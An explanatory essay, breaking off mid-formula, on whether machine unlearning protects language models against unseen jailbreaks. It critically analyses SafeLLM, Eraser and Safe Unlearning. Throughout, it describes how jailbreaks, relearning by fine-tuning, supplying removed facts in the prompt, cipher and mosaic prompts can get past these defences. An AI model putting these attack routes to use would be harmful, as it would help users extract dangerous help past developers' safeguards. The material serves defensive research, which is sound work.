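# Does unlearning harmful knowledge protect a language model against jailbreaks nobody has seen yet?

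## What unlearning is, and what would make it a proactive defence

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the early interest in it to European privacy law. Researchers wanted to honour one person's deletion request without scrapping a whole model trained on that person's data. More recently, several groups have used unlearning to defend language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) against people who try to get dangerous help from them.

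Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, make an unusually strong claim for unlearning as a defence against unseen jailbreaks. Their method scores a model's answer for harm, traces the harm to single tokens (words or pieces of words) and edits the weights that produce them. They write that older defences mostly deal with known threats, whereas token-level unlearning is a "proactive defense paradigm" that also prevents exploitation by "unseen adversarial prompts". They also call the forgetting irreversible. If they are right, a developer could make the edit once and worry much less about new attacks; otherwise, unlearning is another patch for known ones.

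### Jailbreaks, refusals and unlearning

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text that includes harmful material. Developers then add safety training, the simplest form of which is refusal training. They collect harmful questions, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights to make the refusal more probable after the question. They mix in ordinary questions with helpful answers so that the model does not start refusing everything. This procedure trains a response to a kind of question and does not target the knowledge itself.

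A jailbreak is an input that gets round that training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who takes a prompt P that the model normally refuses and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. The attacker needs only a chat window, and can adjust each new attempt based on the last reply.

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train models to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction that looks harmless. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can follow some kinds of input, such as encoded text, that it has never practised refusing. *Generalization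 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second explanation by hypothesizing that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination, because the combination falls outside its safety training.

Refusal training therefore depends on the model recognising a harmful request, whose wording the attacker chooses. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge needed to answer it. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that very different jailbreaks for the same request mostly produce similar replies that draw on the same knowledge, so a defender who removes that knowledge should not have to predict the wording. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) criticises filters and refusal training for leaving the harmful knowledge in the model, where a more advanced attack could retrieve it.

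In practice, an unlearning defence needs two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each entry is a harmful question, a harmful answer and a refusal. The retain set contains harmless questions with helpful answers, to protect the model's other abilities. Their method, Safe Unlearning, makes the harmful answers less likely and the refusals more likely, while keeping the model's behaviour on the retain set steady. Eraser also trains the model to keep its refusals. Unlearning and refusal training are therefore not cleanly separate. A defence of this type usually includes both, so a blocked attack is not enough to show which one was responsible.

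### Reading the two main measures

Researchers mostly measure the strength of a defence by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer. They differ in how they decide what counts as a success. Lu and colleagues have a language model score each reply from 1 to 5 and count anything above 2 as a success. Zhang and colleagues use a trained classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5%. Wei and colleagues sort outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but do not grade whether the on-topic answers are correct. An ASR of 5% can therefore mean different things in different papers. A low ASR can also have several explanations. The model may have lost the knowledge, it may be refusing well, or it may be so damaged that it cannot answer much of anything. Researchers also run ordinary ability tests to detect such general damage.

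Perplexity looks past the reply to the probabilities underneath. For a question $x$ and a fixed answer $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each token a probability of one half on (geometric) average; a perplexity of 10,000 means one in ten thousand. After unlearning, perplexity should be high on harmful answers and roughly unchanged on harmless ones. *SafeLLM* is confusing on this point: a caption says that lower perplexity on harmful content suggests stronger suppression, while the table beneath it runs the other way. The table has the direction right.

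High perplexity is better evidence of forgetting than a refusal is, but it covers only the texts a researcher tests. Zhang and colleagues, for example, take their harmful answers from a separate model without safety training. A defended model that assigns those answers very low probability might still be able to produce the same instructions in other words or after a different opening.

### Removal and suppression

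Suppose a model has learned somebody's phone number from a web page. The developer could train the model to decline requests for it, or put a filter on the output. Both are forms of suppression, because the number is still in the weights and is only harder to reach. For removal, the developer could delete the page from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is very expensive but keeps the page from ever affecting the weights.

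Bogen and colleagues also use the phone number to argue that even removal guarantees less than people expect. The new model was trained on plenty of other phone numbers and may still generate this one. The problem is worse for harmful knowledge. A phone number appears on identifiable pages, but the general ability to work out how to make a toxic molecule can come from patterns across many harmless documents, so nobody can list the documents to delete.

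Researchers disagree about what counts as removal. Bogen and colleagues apply the term output suppression to methods that adjust an already trained model to make bad outputs less likely, and think these methods have more in common with ordinary safety training than with unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, instead sorts methods by intention. It classes many of the methods that change the weights as removal-intended, though it also says that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) think that methods relying on fine-tuning or basic parameter adjustments typically mask a capability and leave the underlying mechanisms largely untouched. Li and colleagues promise in a single sentence both to remove harmful knowledge and to achieve "fine-grained suppression of harmful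 behavior". Editing the weights can remove knowledge or only suppress it, whatever the method is called.

### A meaning of "proactive" that can fail a test

Computer security has long used the terms "reactive" and "proactive", but not consistently. Biggio and Roli (2017) explain them in *Wild Patterns* using the example of spam. Filters analysed the text of emails, so spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and, in 2005, began putting the message inside an image. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, spammers added visual noise, and defenders then trained new detectors on visual features. This contest was reactive because each side was responding to the other's last move. A proactive designer, in their account, imagines the attacks, simulates them and builds countermeasures before release.

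*SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, defines the terms differently: proactive defences act while a model trains, and reactive ones act while it runs. By that definition every unlearning method is proactive, even one that a developer re-runs each week on the latest jailbreaks, so the label could never be false. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) is much stricter. It notes that reactive security protects only against known attacks, and that most defences in its own field could count as reactive because they target an already known type of image distortion.

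To assess SafeLLM's claim, it is useful to define "proactive" relative to a particular attack. A defence is proactive against an attack if it protects against that attack before anyone has used the attack to build or tune it. It is reactive, or a patch, if it protects only after somebody has used examples of the attack to change it. It doesn't matter when the attack was invented. Lu and colleagues trained a refusal baseline on three kinds of jailbreak and left out a fourth, which uses persuasion, to stand in for an unknown attack. This is a fair test, but a weaker one than using an attack invented afterwards, because researchers who know of an attack may unintentionally design the defence to handle it.

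The definition includes "tuning" because an attack left out of training can easily still be used to choose a defence's settings. SafeLLM has a setting for how far an edit may disturb harmless knowledge, and Li and colleagues compare values of it partly by attack success rate. The undefended model's score in that comparison equals its score under the jailbreak prompts in their main results, which suggests that the prompts were the same. If so, those jailbreaks were used to choose the setting, even though they were absent from the training data.

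*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows in a game-theoretic model that a reactive defender can compete with the best fixed proactive defence if it learns from past attacks without overreacting to the latest one. But someone has to notice an attack before it can be patched, and with dangerous knowledge the first successful attack may be enough to cause the harm.

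### Six ways an attack can be unseen

"Unseen" needs the same treatment, because an attack can be new in at least six respects.

1. **A new harmful question.** The attacker asks for something absent from the forget set, though of a kind the forget set covers: a different fraud, say. Zhang and colleagues test for this by dividing 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, into 100 for training and 100 for testing. The step can be a small one. Li and colleagues say that their test questions often share structure and vocabulary with the training questions, and they credit SafeLLM's generalisation to the overlap.

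2. **A new prompt from a known family.** An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same way, such as role-play templates or automatically optimised suffixes. The defender has used some members of the family, and the attacker brings another.

3. **A new family.** Nothing that works this way went into the defence. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, made the equivalent demand of image classifiers, and invented four attacks for the purpose because the usual tests covered such a narrow range. Combinations of known families probably belong here too, if the hypothesis about combined techniques holds.

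4. **An attack adapted to the defended model.** Replaying prompts that once worked on an undefended model is a much easier test to pass than running the search again on the defended one. The attacker's access matters as well, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) accordingly treats attackers who can use the model's weights separately from those who can only send it text.

5. **A new route.** Here the attacker does more than reword the request. One option is to change the weights by further training, which anyone can do with a model whose weights are public, and which some companies offer as a paid service. Another is to put the missing material into the prompt and let the model reason from it, which Bogen and colleagues, borrowing the term from other researchers, call "ununlearning". Barez and colleagues list resistance to relearning as a separate requirement from generalising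 to other wordings, and add that a model might rebuild a lost capability out of harmless knowledge it has kept.

6. **A new field of harm.** The forget set covers theft and fraud, and the attacker asks about pathogens. The border with a new question is blurry, but a benchmark with labelled categories helps. Zhang and colleagues use one with 16 categories of risk, taken from regulations and policy documents, after unlearning on HarmBench.

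A real attack can be new in several of these respects at once, and a defence can do well on one and badly on another. *JPU* (2026) describes an unlearning defence that trains with a buffer of jailbreaks drawn from three predefined attack types. It is a patch against those types, although it could still be proactive against harmful questions it never trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained Safe Unlearning without any jailbreak prompts, so every jailbreak family is new to it, and any protection it gives against them is proactive. But if it failed in some field of harm and its developers responded by adding examples from that field to the forget set, it would become a patch in that field.

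As Li and colleagues word it, SafeLLM's claim covers all six. "Unseen adversarial prompts" sets no limit on attack family, subject or adaptation, and "irreversible" should cover an attacker who retrains the weights. Their test set is narrower. They used four published attack methods to make fifteen adversarial prompts, and combined these with harmful questions, many of them outside the training data. This design can test how well the defence handles new questions and, apart from the doubt about tuning, attack families left out of training. It does not test changed weights or prompts that supply the missing knowledge.

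## The argument that removing knowledge stops every attack that needs it

The case for unlearning as a proactive defence does not depend on the form of any particular attack, which is why it could extend to attacks nobody has invented. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues supply most of the reasoning:

1. Jailbreak prompts for the same harmful request differ widely, but the answers they obtain converge on the same content.
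2. A model needs certain knowledge to produce that content.
3. Unlearning removes that knowledge from the model.
4. Therefore no prompt, old or new, can draw the content out.

Lu and colleagues conclude that if a developer completely removes the relevant knowledge, the model can no longer answer. This is close to right, but it is hard to apply to real models, which answer all sorts of questions and accept whatever text a user gives them.

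### Do harmful answers converge?

Zhang and colleagues looked for convergence inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, by plotting its internal representations of various texts in two dimensions, so that texts the model represents similarly appear close together. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster. The same questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts formed separate clusters, which would explain why a model trained to refuse the plain questions often fails to refuse the wrapped ones. Harmful answers, however, clustered together, apart from ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

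This gives the first premise some support, but a plot like this can't show how the answers are alike. Harmful answers share a format as well as facts, since they tend to agree to the request and then list numbered steps. Zhang and colleagues found that their training had also suppressed stock openings such as "Here's a plan" where a harmful answer would follow. A defence could block many answers by suppressing their openings without removing anything that comes after.

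Whether harmful answers converge also depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues sampled two harmful answers to a question about building a bomb and found largely the same materials and steps. Two answers to a request for an article minimising a genocide used different arguments and different supposed evidence. Because there are many ways to fabricate a case, a developer has no fixed body of content to erase. Zhang and colleagues' own defence also failed on two other kinds of harm, which they say have the same problem. One is implicit harm, where a model asked to sort people's profiles by nationality can produce a discriminatory result without using any dangerous fact. The other is harm that depends on context or policy, as with instructions for a chemical sprayer, which a farmer or a poisoner could use.

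A defender of the argument can concede these cases and apply it only to procedures that have few workable routes. This is reasonable because the argument still covers many of the requests that worry people most, including those about weapons, but it covers much less than a general defence against "unseen adversarial prompts" would.

### What counts as harmful knowledge

In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues define harmful knowledge as all the information necessary for creating a harmful response, from a single racist joke to the steps for making a bomb. This definition makes the second premise true automatically. But the information necessary for a weapon recipe includes a lot of ordinary chemistry, and removing all of it would ruin the model for students and chemists. Developers actually unlearn only a list of sample answers, plus whatever else the training happens to affect. Removing this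 narrower set is feasible, but it's not obvious that the model needs it to answer. The argument seems stronger than it is if "knowledge" has the broad meaning in one premise and the narrow meaning in the next.

When Lu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model only to lose harmful answers, it could no longer list the ordinary uses of a chemical that appears in bomb-making instructions. The original model had listed nine, including food preservation and fertiliser. Lu and colleagues treated this as damage and added a step to their method, Eraser, to prevent it. They used another model to extract every entity named in the harmful answers, generated questions about each one, and trained the model to keep answering those questions as the original did.

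Zhang and colleagues checked for the same kind of damage by asking 100 harmless questions close to the material they had unlearned. Llama-3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral-v0.3, another small open model, to 99%. These results are good for users, but they also mean that the developers deliberately kept much of what goes into a harmful answer.

### Rebuilding the answer from permitted knowledge

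Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which can be a localised fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge across different fields. A model that has unlearned a security exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts, and one that has unlearned one route to a dangerous substance might work out another from different starting materials.

Barez and colleagues offer these as possibilities and do not measure how often they happen. The concern seems small for the models in most unlearning experiments, which are small themselves, because a model that struggles with undergraduate chemistry is unlikely to invent a new synthesis after losing the published one. But the concern grows as models get better at reasoning, so a test on a weak model could overstate how well the same defence would protect a strong one.

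A developer could respond by unlearning the building blocks too, but this makes the model less useful, as Eraser's chemical example shows. Barez and colleagues point out that it may also make the model less safe, because a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings. The model's other safeguards may depend on some of the knowledge a developer would like to remove.

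### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker does not have to wait for the model to rebuild removed knowledge, because language models can learn from material in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "ununlearning", argues that in-context learning undermines even perfect removal.

Their main example uses animals. They call basic features such as "big", "striped" and "gallops" axioms, and the concepts a model builds from them theorems. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. If a developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for permitted concepts such as the zebra. A user can then reintroduce the tiger by describing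 a big striped cat, under any name.

In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the forbidden material. The claim is that some added context $c$ gives

$$\hat M(c+\hat X)\approx M(\hat X).$$

On the classic definition, even perfect unlearning would only produce a model that never saw the forbidden data. Such a model could still use the forbidden concept once someone explained it, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no improvement in unlearning would prevent this. They do not claim that unlearning is useless, but they recommend filtering the model's inputs and outputs as well, though they expect filters to have limits too.

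This argument has no experiments behind it, and its strength depends on how much information the attacker has to supply. The tiger is an easy case because its definition takes three words. An attacker who had to paste in a complete weapon recipe would gain nothing by getting it back. The dangerous cases lie in between, where a user supplies a definition or a few published facts and the model does the difficult reasoning. Shumailov and colleagues' bomb example is less worrying than it sounds, because the developer in it removes only uses of the word "bomb" and leaves the chemistry in the model. If unlearning also removed the procedure, the attacker would have to supply more. Researchers can test how much more directly, using models trained without the harmful material.

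### Harm in combinations and uses of words

SafeLLM adds to the general argument the assumption that the harm in an answer lies in particular tokens. In one example from Li and colleagues, about malware, the probability of "viruses" falls from 0.538 to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The edited model can still explain what computer viruses are, as a developer would want, so the suppression depends on context. An attacker can therefore try to make a harmful request resemble a harmless one. Instructions for forging banknotes could also avoid a telltale word that advice to shopkeepers on spotting forgeries would use repeatedly.

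Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that whether a text is harmful depends on what it means and how somebody uses it. They study filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and prove that filtering outputs by meaning is impossible under certain assumptions. Suppose the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher. A harmful text is still harmful in cipher if the user can decode it, and any innocent-looking output could be a harmful text under some transformation. A filter that doesn't know which transformations the user knows must therefore block everything or allow everything.

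This proof applies less to unlearning than to filters, because a model must be able to produce a harmful answer before it can encode one, so truly removing the knowledge would defeat the cipher attack. Glukhov and colleagues also say that they did not consider methods that work on a model's internal representations. Their results bear indirectly on SafeLLM, whose first stage uses a classifier and the model itself to score an answer for harm. If the score is below the threshold, SafeLLM makes no edit. For program code, Glukhov and colleagues appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but a similar problem arises in practice in malware detection.

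Their other attack is harder for unlearning to deal with. In what they call a mosaic prompt, a user divides a forbidden result $w$ into permitted pieces $e_1,\dots,e_n$ and a structure $S$ that joins them:

$$w=S(e_1,e_2,\dots,e_n).$$

A user can request each piece of a harmful program in a separate conversation and assemble the pieces outside the model. Ransomware, for instance, consists of functions that can each be harmless and have ordinary uses. Deleting the whole program from the model's knowledge does not help much if every component stays, and deleting the components would make the model a worse programming assistant.

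A defender's best reply comes from Glukhov and colleagues themselves, who point out that the user has to know the structure and which pieces to ask for. In the extreme case, the pieces are letters of the alphabet, and a user who can arrange them into the forbidden text already has it. So unlearning may still protect against novices, who don't know what to ask. But the reply is weaker if the model will also explain the structure, or if it controls software tools that could combine its outputs without the user understanding them.

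### From the listed answers to every answer

Set all of these objections aside, and suppose that the harmful content is fixed, that the model can't rebuild it and that the attacker can't supply it. A gap remains between what unlearning methods optimise and what their developers conclude. For $N$ harmful questions $x_i$ with sample answers $y_i$, a typical method lowers an average such as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

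where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Eraser uses an average of this form, with random text added before and after each question to imitate jailbreaks. Safe Unlearning, Zhang and colleagues' method, averages a related function of each answer's probability. The claim that no prompt can draw out the content is about a different quantity. If $H$ is the set of all harmful answers, in every possible wording, the claim requires

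$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{y\in H}p_\theta(y\mid q)\le\varepsilon$$

for some very small $\varepsilon$, where $q$ ranges over every prompt anyone could write.

A low average does not imply this bound, because some of the listed answers can still be probable. If 99 answers have probability 10⁻⁹ and one still has probability 0.5, their geometric average is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, which looks like excellent forgetting. The average also leaves out every wording not on the list, and a thousand improbable wordings of the same answer can together make that answer probable. Finally, the average covers only the prompts used in training. Eraser's random additions widen that range, but an attacker searches for additions that work.

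Developers rely on generalisation to bridge this gap. Lu and colleagues expect answers to the same question to resemble each other, so that forgetting one "may generalize to others". Zhang and colleagues think the effect carries over to unrelated questions because harmful answers cluster together. They could well be right for most prompts and wordings, but an attacker needs only one prompt or wording to which the forgetting does not generalise.

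The following calculation is an illustration and combines a reported number with an invented one. Li and colleagues report that in an answer about forging money the probability of the token "counterfeit" fell from 0.350 to 6 × 10⁻⁹. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so nearly the whole 0.35 went to other tokens, and Li and colleagues do not report which. Assume that nine tenths of it went to refusals or nonsense, and one tenth to synonyms that let the harmful answer continue. Each try then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. If an attacker makes 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

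$$1-(1-0.035)^{100}\approx 0.97.$$

The attacker still almost always succeeds, even though the original token has almost no probability left. If only a hundredth of the freed probability reached synonyms, the attacker's chance of success would be about 30%; if none did, it would be less than one in a million. The share that reaches synonyms matters far more than whether the original token's probability ends at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The calculation may overstate the attacker's chance against SafeLLM, because a synonym only lets the answer continue and the edits may suppress later tokens too. It may also understate that chance, because it assumes the attacker repeats one prompt and never looks for a better one.

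Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how much a better prompt might achieve. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved one, with weight $1-\alpha$. Without a prompt, $\alpha$ may be minute. But each sentence of a prompt that resembles the bad component's output is evidence for that component, and the model shifts weight towards it. If $\beta$ measures how strongly an average sentence of this kind separates the two components, some prompt of about

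$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's level or below it.

Because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes less likely, making that component rarer gives a defender little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimate possible values of $\beta$ between 5 and 20 from experiments on Llama models. At those values, making the bad component a billion times less likely would lengthen the required prompt by only one to four sentences. They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open, safety-trained model from 2023, by feeding it disagreeable statements from a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. About three sentences were enough to make the model behave disagreeably.

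This theorem doesn't apply directly to unlearning. Wolf and colleagues wrote about ordinary safety training and behaviours such as disagreeableness, and a real model may not divide neatly into two components. A prompt that brings out a malicious persona also can't restore facts that the persona no longer has. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be greater than zero, so it applies only to defences that leave harmful answers possible, however rare. We can't tell from a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁹ on one token after one prompt whether unlearning has made harmful answers impossible or only rare.

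## How unlearning changes the model's weights

What an unlearning method does to the weights determines whether a harmful answer becomes impossible or only rare. SafeLLM uses a formula to calculate a change to one part of the model. Most competing methods instead train the model further on examples. Some of these methods lower the probability of harmful answers, and others disrupt the model's internal states as it produces them.

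### Feed-forward layers as memories

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the token's hidden state, a long list of numbers, and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on each token's state separately. Li and colleagues adopt Mor Geva and colleagues' picture of the feed-forward part as a memory with many slots. Slot $i$ has a key $k_i$, which detects a pattern in the hidden state $x$, and a value $v_i$, which the slot adds to the state when the pattern is present:

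$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i).$$

Here $d_m$ is the number of slots, $m_i$ is the strength of the match, and $f$ is a function that typically replaces negative numbers with zero. A value raises the probability of a token if it points in the same direction as that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. If a few slots greatly raise the probability of "counterfeit" when somebody asks about forging money, a developer could try to change what those slots add.

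SafeLLM's editing formula uses "key" in a slightly different sense, to mean the whole list of match strengths $(m_1,\dots,m_{d_m})$ that a context produces, so a key belongs to a context rather than a slot. The values form the columns of a matrix $W_0$, and the layer's output is $W_0$ times the key. The layer gives similar outputs for two prompts with similar keys, so an edit made for one partly carries over to the other.

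### SafeLLM step by step

The procedure handles one prompt at a time:

1. Generate an answer $Y$ to the prompt.

2. Score the answer for harm with
$$f_{\text{eval}}(Y)=\alpha P_{\text{toxic}}(Y)+(1-\alpha)P_{\text{LLM}}(Y).$$
$P_{\text{toxic}}$ comes from an outside classifier. $P_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model itself picks "harmful" when a prompt asks it to judge the answer. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

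3. Stop if the score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, and leave the weights alone.

4. Otherwise, for each token $w_i$ in the answer, calculate how strongly the feed-forward values push towards it, $(m_iv_i)\cdot\text{Embedding}(w_i)$, and multiply by $\log P(w_i)$. The token with the highest result is the target, $w_s$.

5. Switch off the feed-forward output of each layer in turn, and choose the layer whose loss lowers the probability of $w_s$ most.

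6. Let $K_{w_s}$ be the harmful key at that layer and $V_m$ the output the layer should give instead. Calculate the gap $E=V_m-W_0K_{w_s}$.

7. Find the change of weights $\Delta$ that solves
$$\min_\Delta\ \|\Delta K_{w_s}-E\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\Delta K_c\|_F^2\le\theta^2\|K_c\|_F^2.$$
The columns of $K_c$ are keys from harmless text, $\theta$ limits how far the outputs for those keys may move, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

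8. Add $\Delta$ to $W_0$.

Step 7 needs no training run, because the problem has a solution in closed form:

$$\Delta=E\,K_{w_s}^{\top}\big(K_{w_s}K_{w_s}^{\top}+\lambda K_cK_c^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the harmless keys get, and a stricter limit $\theta$ corresponds to a larger $\lambda$.

Li and colleagues prefer to vary $\alpha$ in proportion to the classifier's share of the sum of the two harm scores, so the combined score leans towards the higher one. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.82 instead of their average, 0.5. This is a sensible choice for a defence, since a harmful answer escapes editing only if both judges score it low.

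The tracing in step 4 doesn't measure harm. Li and colleagues describe such a measure, how much deleting a token from the answer lowers the harm score, but their algorithm doesn't use it. As printed, the algorithm could trace a harmful answer to an ordinary word that the layers happen to push strongly.

The multiplication by $\log P(w_i)$ also has the wrong sign. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so a strong push towards a token gives a very negative product. Picking the highest product then favours tokens with a weak push, or ones the layer pushes against. Multiplying by the probability itself or flipping the sign of the logarithm would fix this, but the two repairs can select different tokens. Suppose token A has a push of 2 and a probability of 0.5, while token B has a push of 1 and a probability of 0.01. The first repair gives 1.0 for A and 0.01 for B, which selects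 A. The second gives about 1.4 and 4.6, which selects B. The stated purpose is to account for how often the model generates a token, so the code probably uses the first.

More seriously, Li and colleagues never define $V_m$, the output that the layer should give after the edit. At one point they describe it as the value associated with the harmful key, but if that meant the value already there, $E$ would be zero and nothing would change. $V_m$ could be zero, which would delete the layer's contribution in that context, or it could be an output that leads to a refusal, which would make the edit another form of refusal training. The formula is the same for all of these choices, although they differ a lot in whether they remove knowledge or redirect the model away from it. Li and colleagues also describe editing several layers in the text, but their algorithm changes only one.

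Every SafeLLM edit starts from a harmful answer the model has already given. If the model refuses, the procedure stops at step 3. Li and colleagues say they used no jailbreak prompts in training, and their undefended Vicuna model (a small open chat model from 2023) answered only 5% of the plain training questions harmfully. Taken literally, this means that about 26 of the 520 questions would have triggered an edit. The researchers may have obtained harmful answers in some other way, but they don't describe one. SafeLLM has no step that looks for future attacks, so any protection against them has to come from the edit carrying over to keys it was not computed for.

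### A worked edit

A memory with two slots is enough to show when an edit carries over. Let the harmful key be $(1,0)$, the one harmless key $(0.6,0.8)$ and $\lambda=1$. The matrix to invert is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},$$

and its inverse is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-0.75&2.125\end{pmatrix}.$$

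Multiplying by the harmful key selects the top row, so $\Delta=E\cdot(1,-0.75)$. This edit does what a developer would want. The harmful key receives the whole edit, since $1\times1-0.75\times0=1$, and the harmless key's output does not change, since $0.6-0.75\times0.8=0$.

Suppose an attacker writes a new prompt whose key is $(0.8,0.6)$. This prompt gets $0.8-0.45=0.35$ of the edit. If the harmless key were left out of the problem, the smallest sufficient edit would be $E\cdot(1,0)$, and the new prompt would get 0.8 of it. Protecting harmless text therefore removes more than half of the protection against this attack.

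This happens because the new key resembles the harmless key (cosine similarity 0.96) more than the harmful one (0.8). A prompt with key $(0.8,-0.6)$ is just as similar to the harmful key but has a cosine similarity of 0 with the harmless one, and it gets 1.25 times the edit. The edit therefore carries over well to attacks that look like the original request or like no particular kind of request, but badly to attacks that look like permitted requests. Many jailbreaks are of the latter kind, since they present a harmful question as fiction, teaching or safety research, and an attacker can write one without knowing anything about keys.

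A partial edit may still be enough to suppress a harmful token, though. In the forgery example, SafeLLM lowered the probability of "counterfeit" from 0.350 to 6 × 10⁻⁹. If the token's log-odds fall in proportion to the share of the edit that a prompt gets, a prompt that gets 35% of the edit would leave the probability at about 0.0009, which is still low. A prompt that gets 10% would leave it at about 0.08. With two slots, a prompt would get that little of the edit only if its key lay within about five degrees of the harmless key. If real keys behave like this, the range of keys where the edit is too weak is narrow, but it is close to the keys of requests that the model has to keep answering.

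Real layers have thousands of slots and the developer protects many harmless keys, so the two goals can conflict. If the example includes a second harmless key, $(0.8,-0.6)$, the two harmless keys cover every direction, and the formula gives $\Delta=E\cdot(0.5,0)$. The harmful key gets half of the edit, while the harmless keys get 0.3 and 0.4 of it. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the harmful key's share to 0.91 but disturbs the harmless keys nearly twice as much. Li and colleagues found this trade-off in Vicuna. When they loosened the limit $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, attacks succeeded less often, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 67.9% to 45.8%.

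They then replaced the fixed limit with one that adapts to each edit. They solve the problem without the constraint, measure how far that solution $\Delta_0$ moves the outputs, and allow slightly more than that:

$$\theta_0=\frac{\|\Delta_0K\|_F^2}{\|K\|_F^2},\qquad\theta=1.1\,\theta_0.$$

The paper doesn't say whether $K$ means the harmful or the harmless keys, and it squares the norms in the new limit but not in the limit set by $\theta$. If $K$ means the harmless keys and the squares are a mistake, the unconstrained edit always satisfies the new limit, so the constraint has no effect. The reported results vary with the multiplier, so the code presumably uses a different constraint. This ambiguity matters for new attacks because how strongly the harmless keys are protected determines how much of the edit applies to a disguised request.

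### Lowering the probability of whole answers

Eraser and Safe Unlearning use a collection of harmful answers to change the weights in many small training steps, rather than calculating an edit from one answer. Nobody chooses a token or a layer, and training can change any weights that help.

Lu and colleagues train Eraser to minimise

$$L=\max(0,\gamma+L_f)+L_h+L_r.$$

$L_f$ is the average log-probability of the harmful answers. $L_h$ measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original model's on the added harmless questions about entities, and $L_r$ measures the same drift on refusals. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the cap $\gamma$, training could keep making harmful answers less likely until it ruined the model. Once $L_f$ falls to $-\gamma$, only the preserving terms $L_h$ and $L_r$ remain active.

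Lu and colleagues set Eraser's cap $\gamma$ to 2. Their formula sums log-probabilities over a whole answer. With a sum, the cap would stop the unlearning before it began, because a 100-token answer with a perplexity of 2 already has a log-probability of about −69. So they presumably average over tokens, as training software usually does. Unlearning then stops when harmful answers reach a perplexity of about $e^2\approx7.4$. This is very mild forgetting compared with Safe Unlearning, for which Zhang and colleagues report perplexities above half a million. If Lu and colleagues do average over tokens, a good part of Eraser's protection probably comes from its refusals.

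Safe Unlearning weakens the push gradually instead of cutting it off:

$$L_h=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta r)\big],\qquad r=\log P_\theta(y_h\mid x)-\log P_0(y_h\mid x).$$

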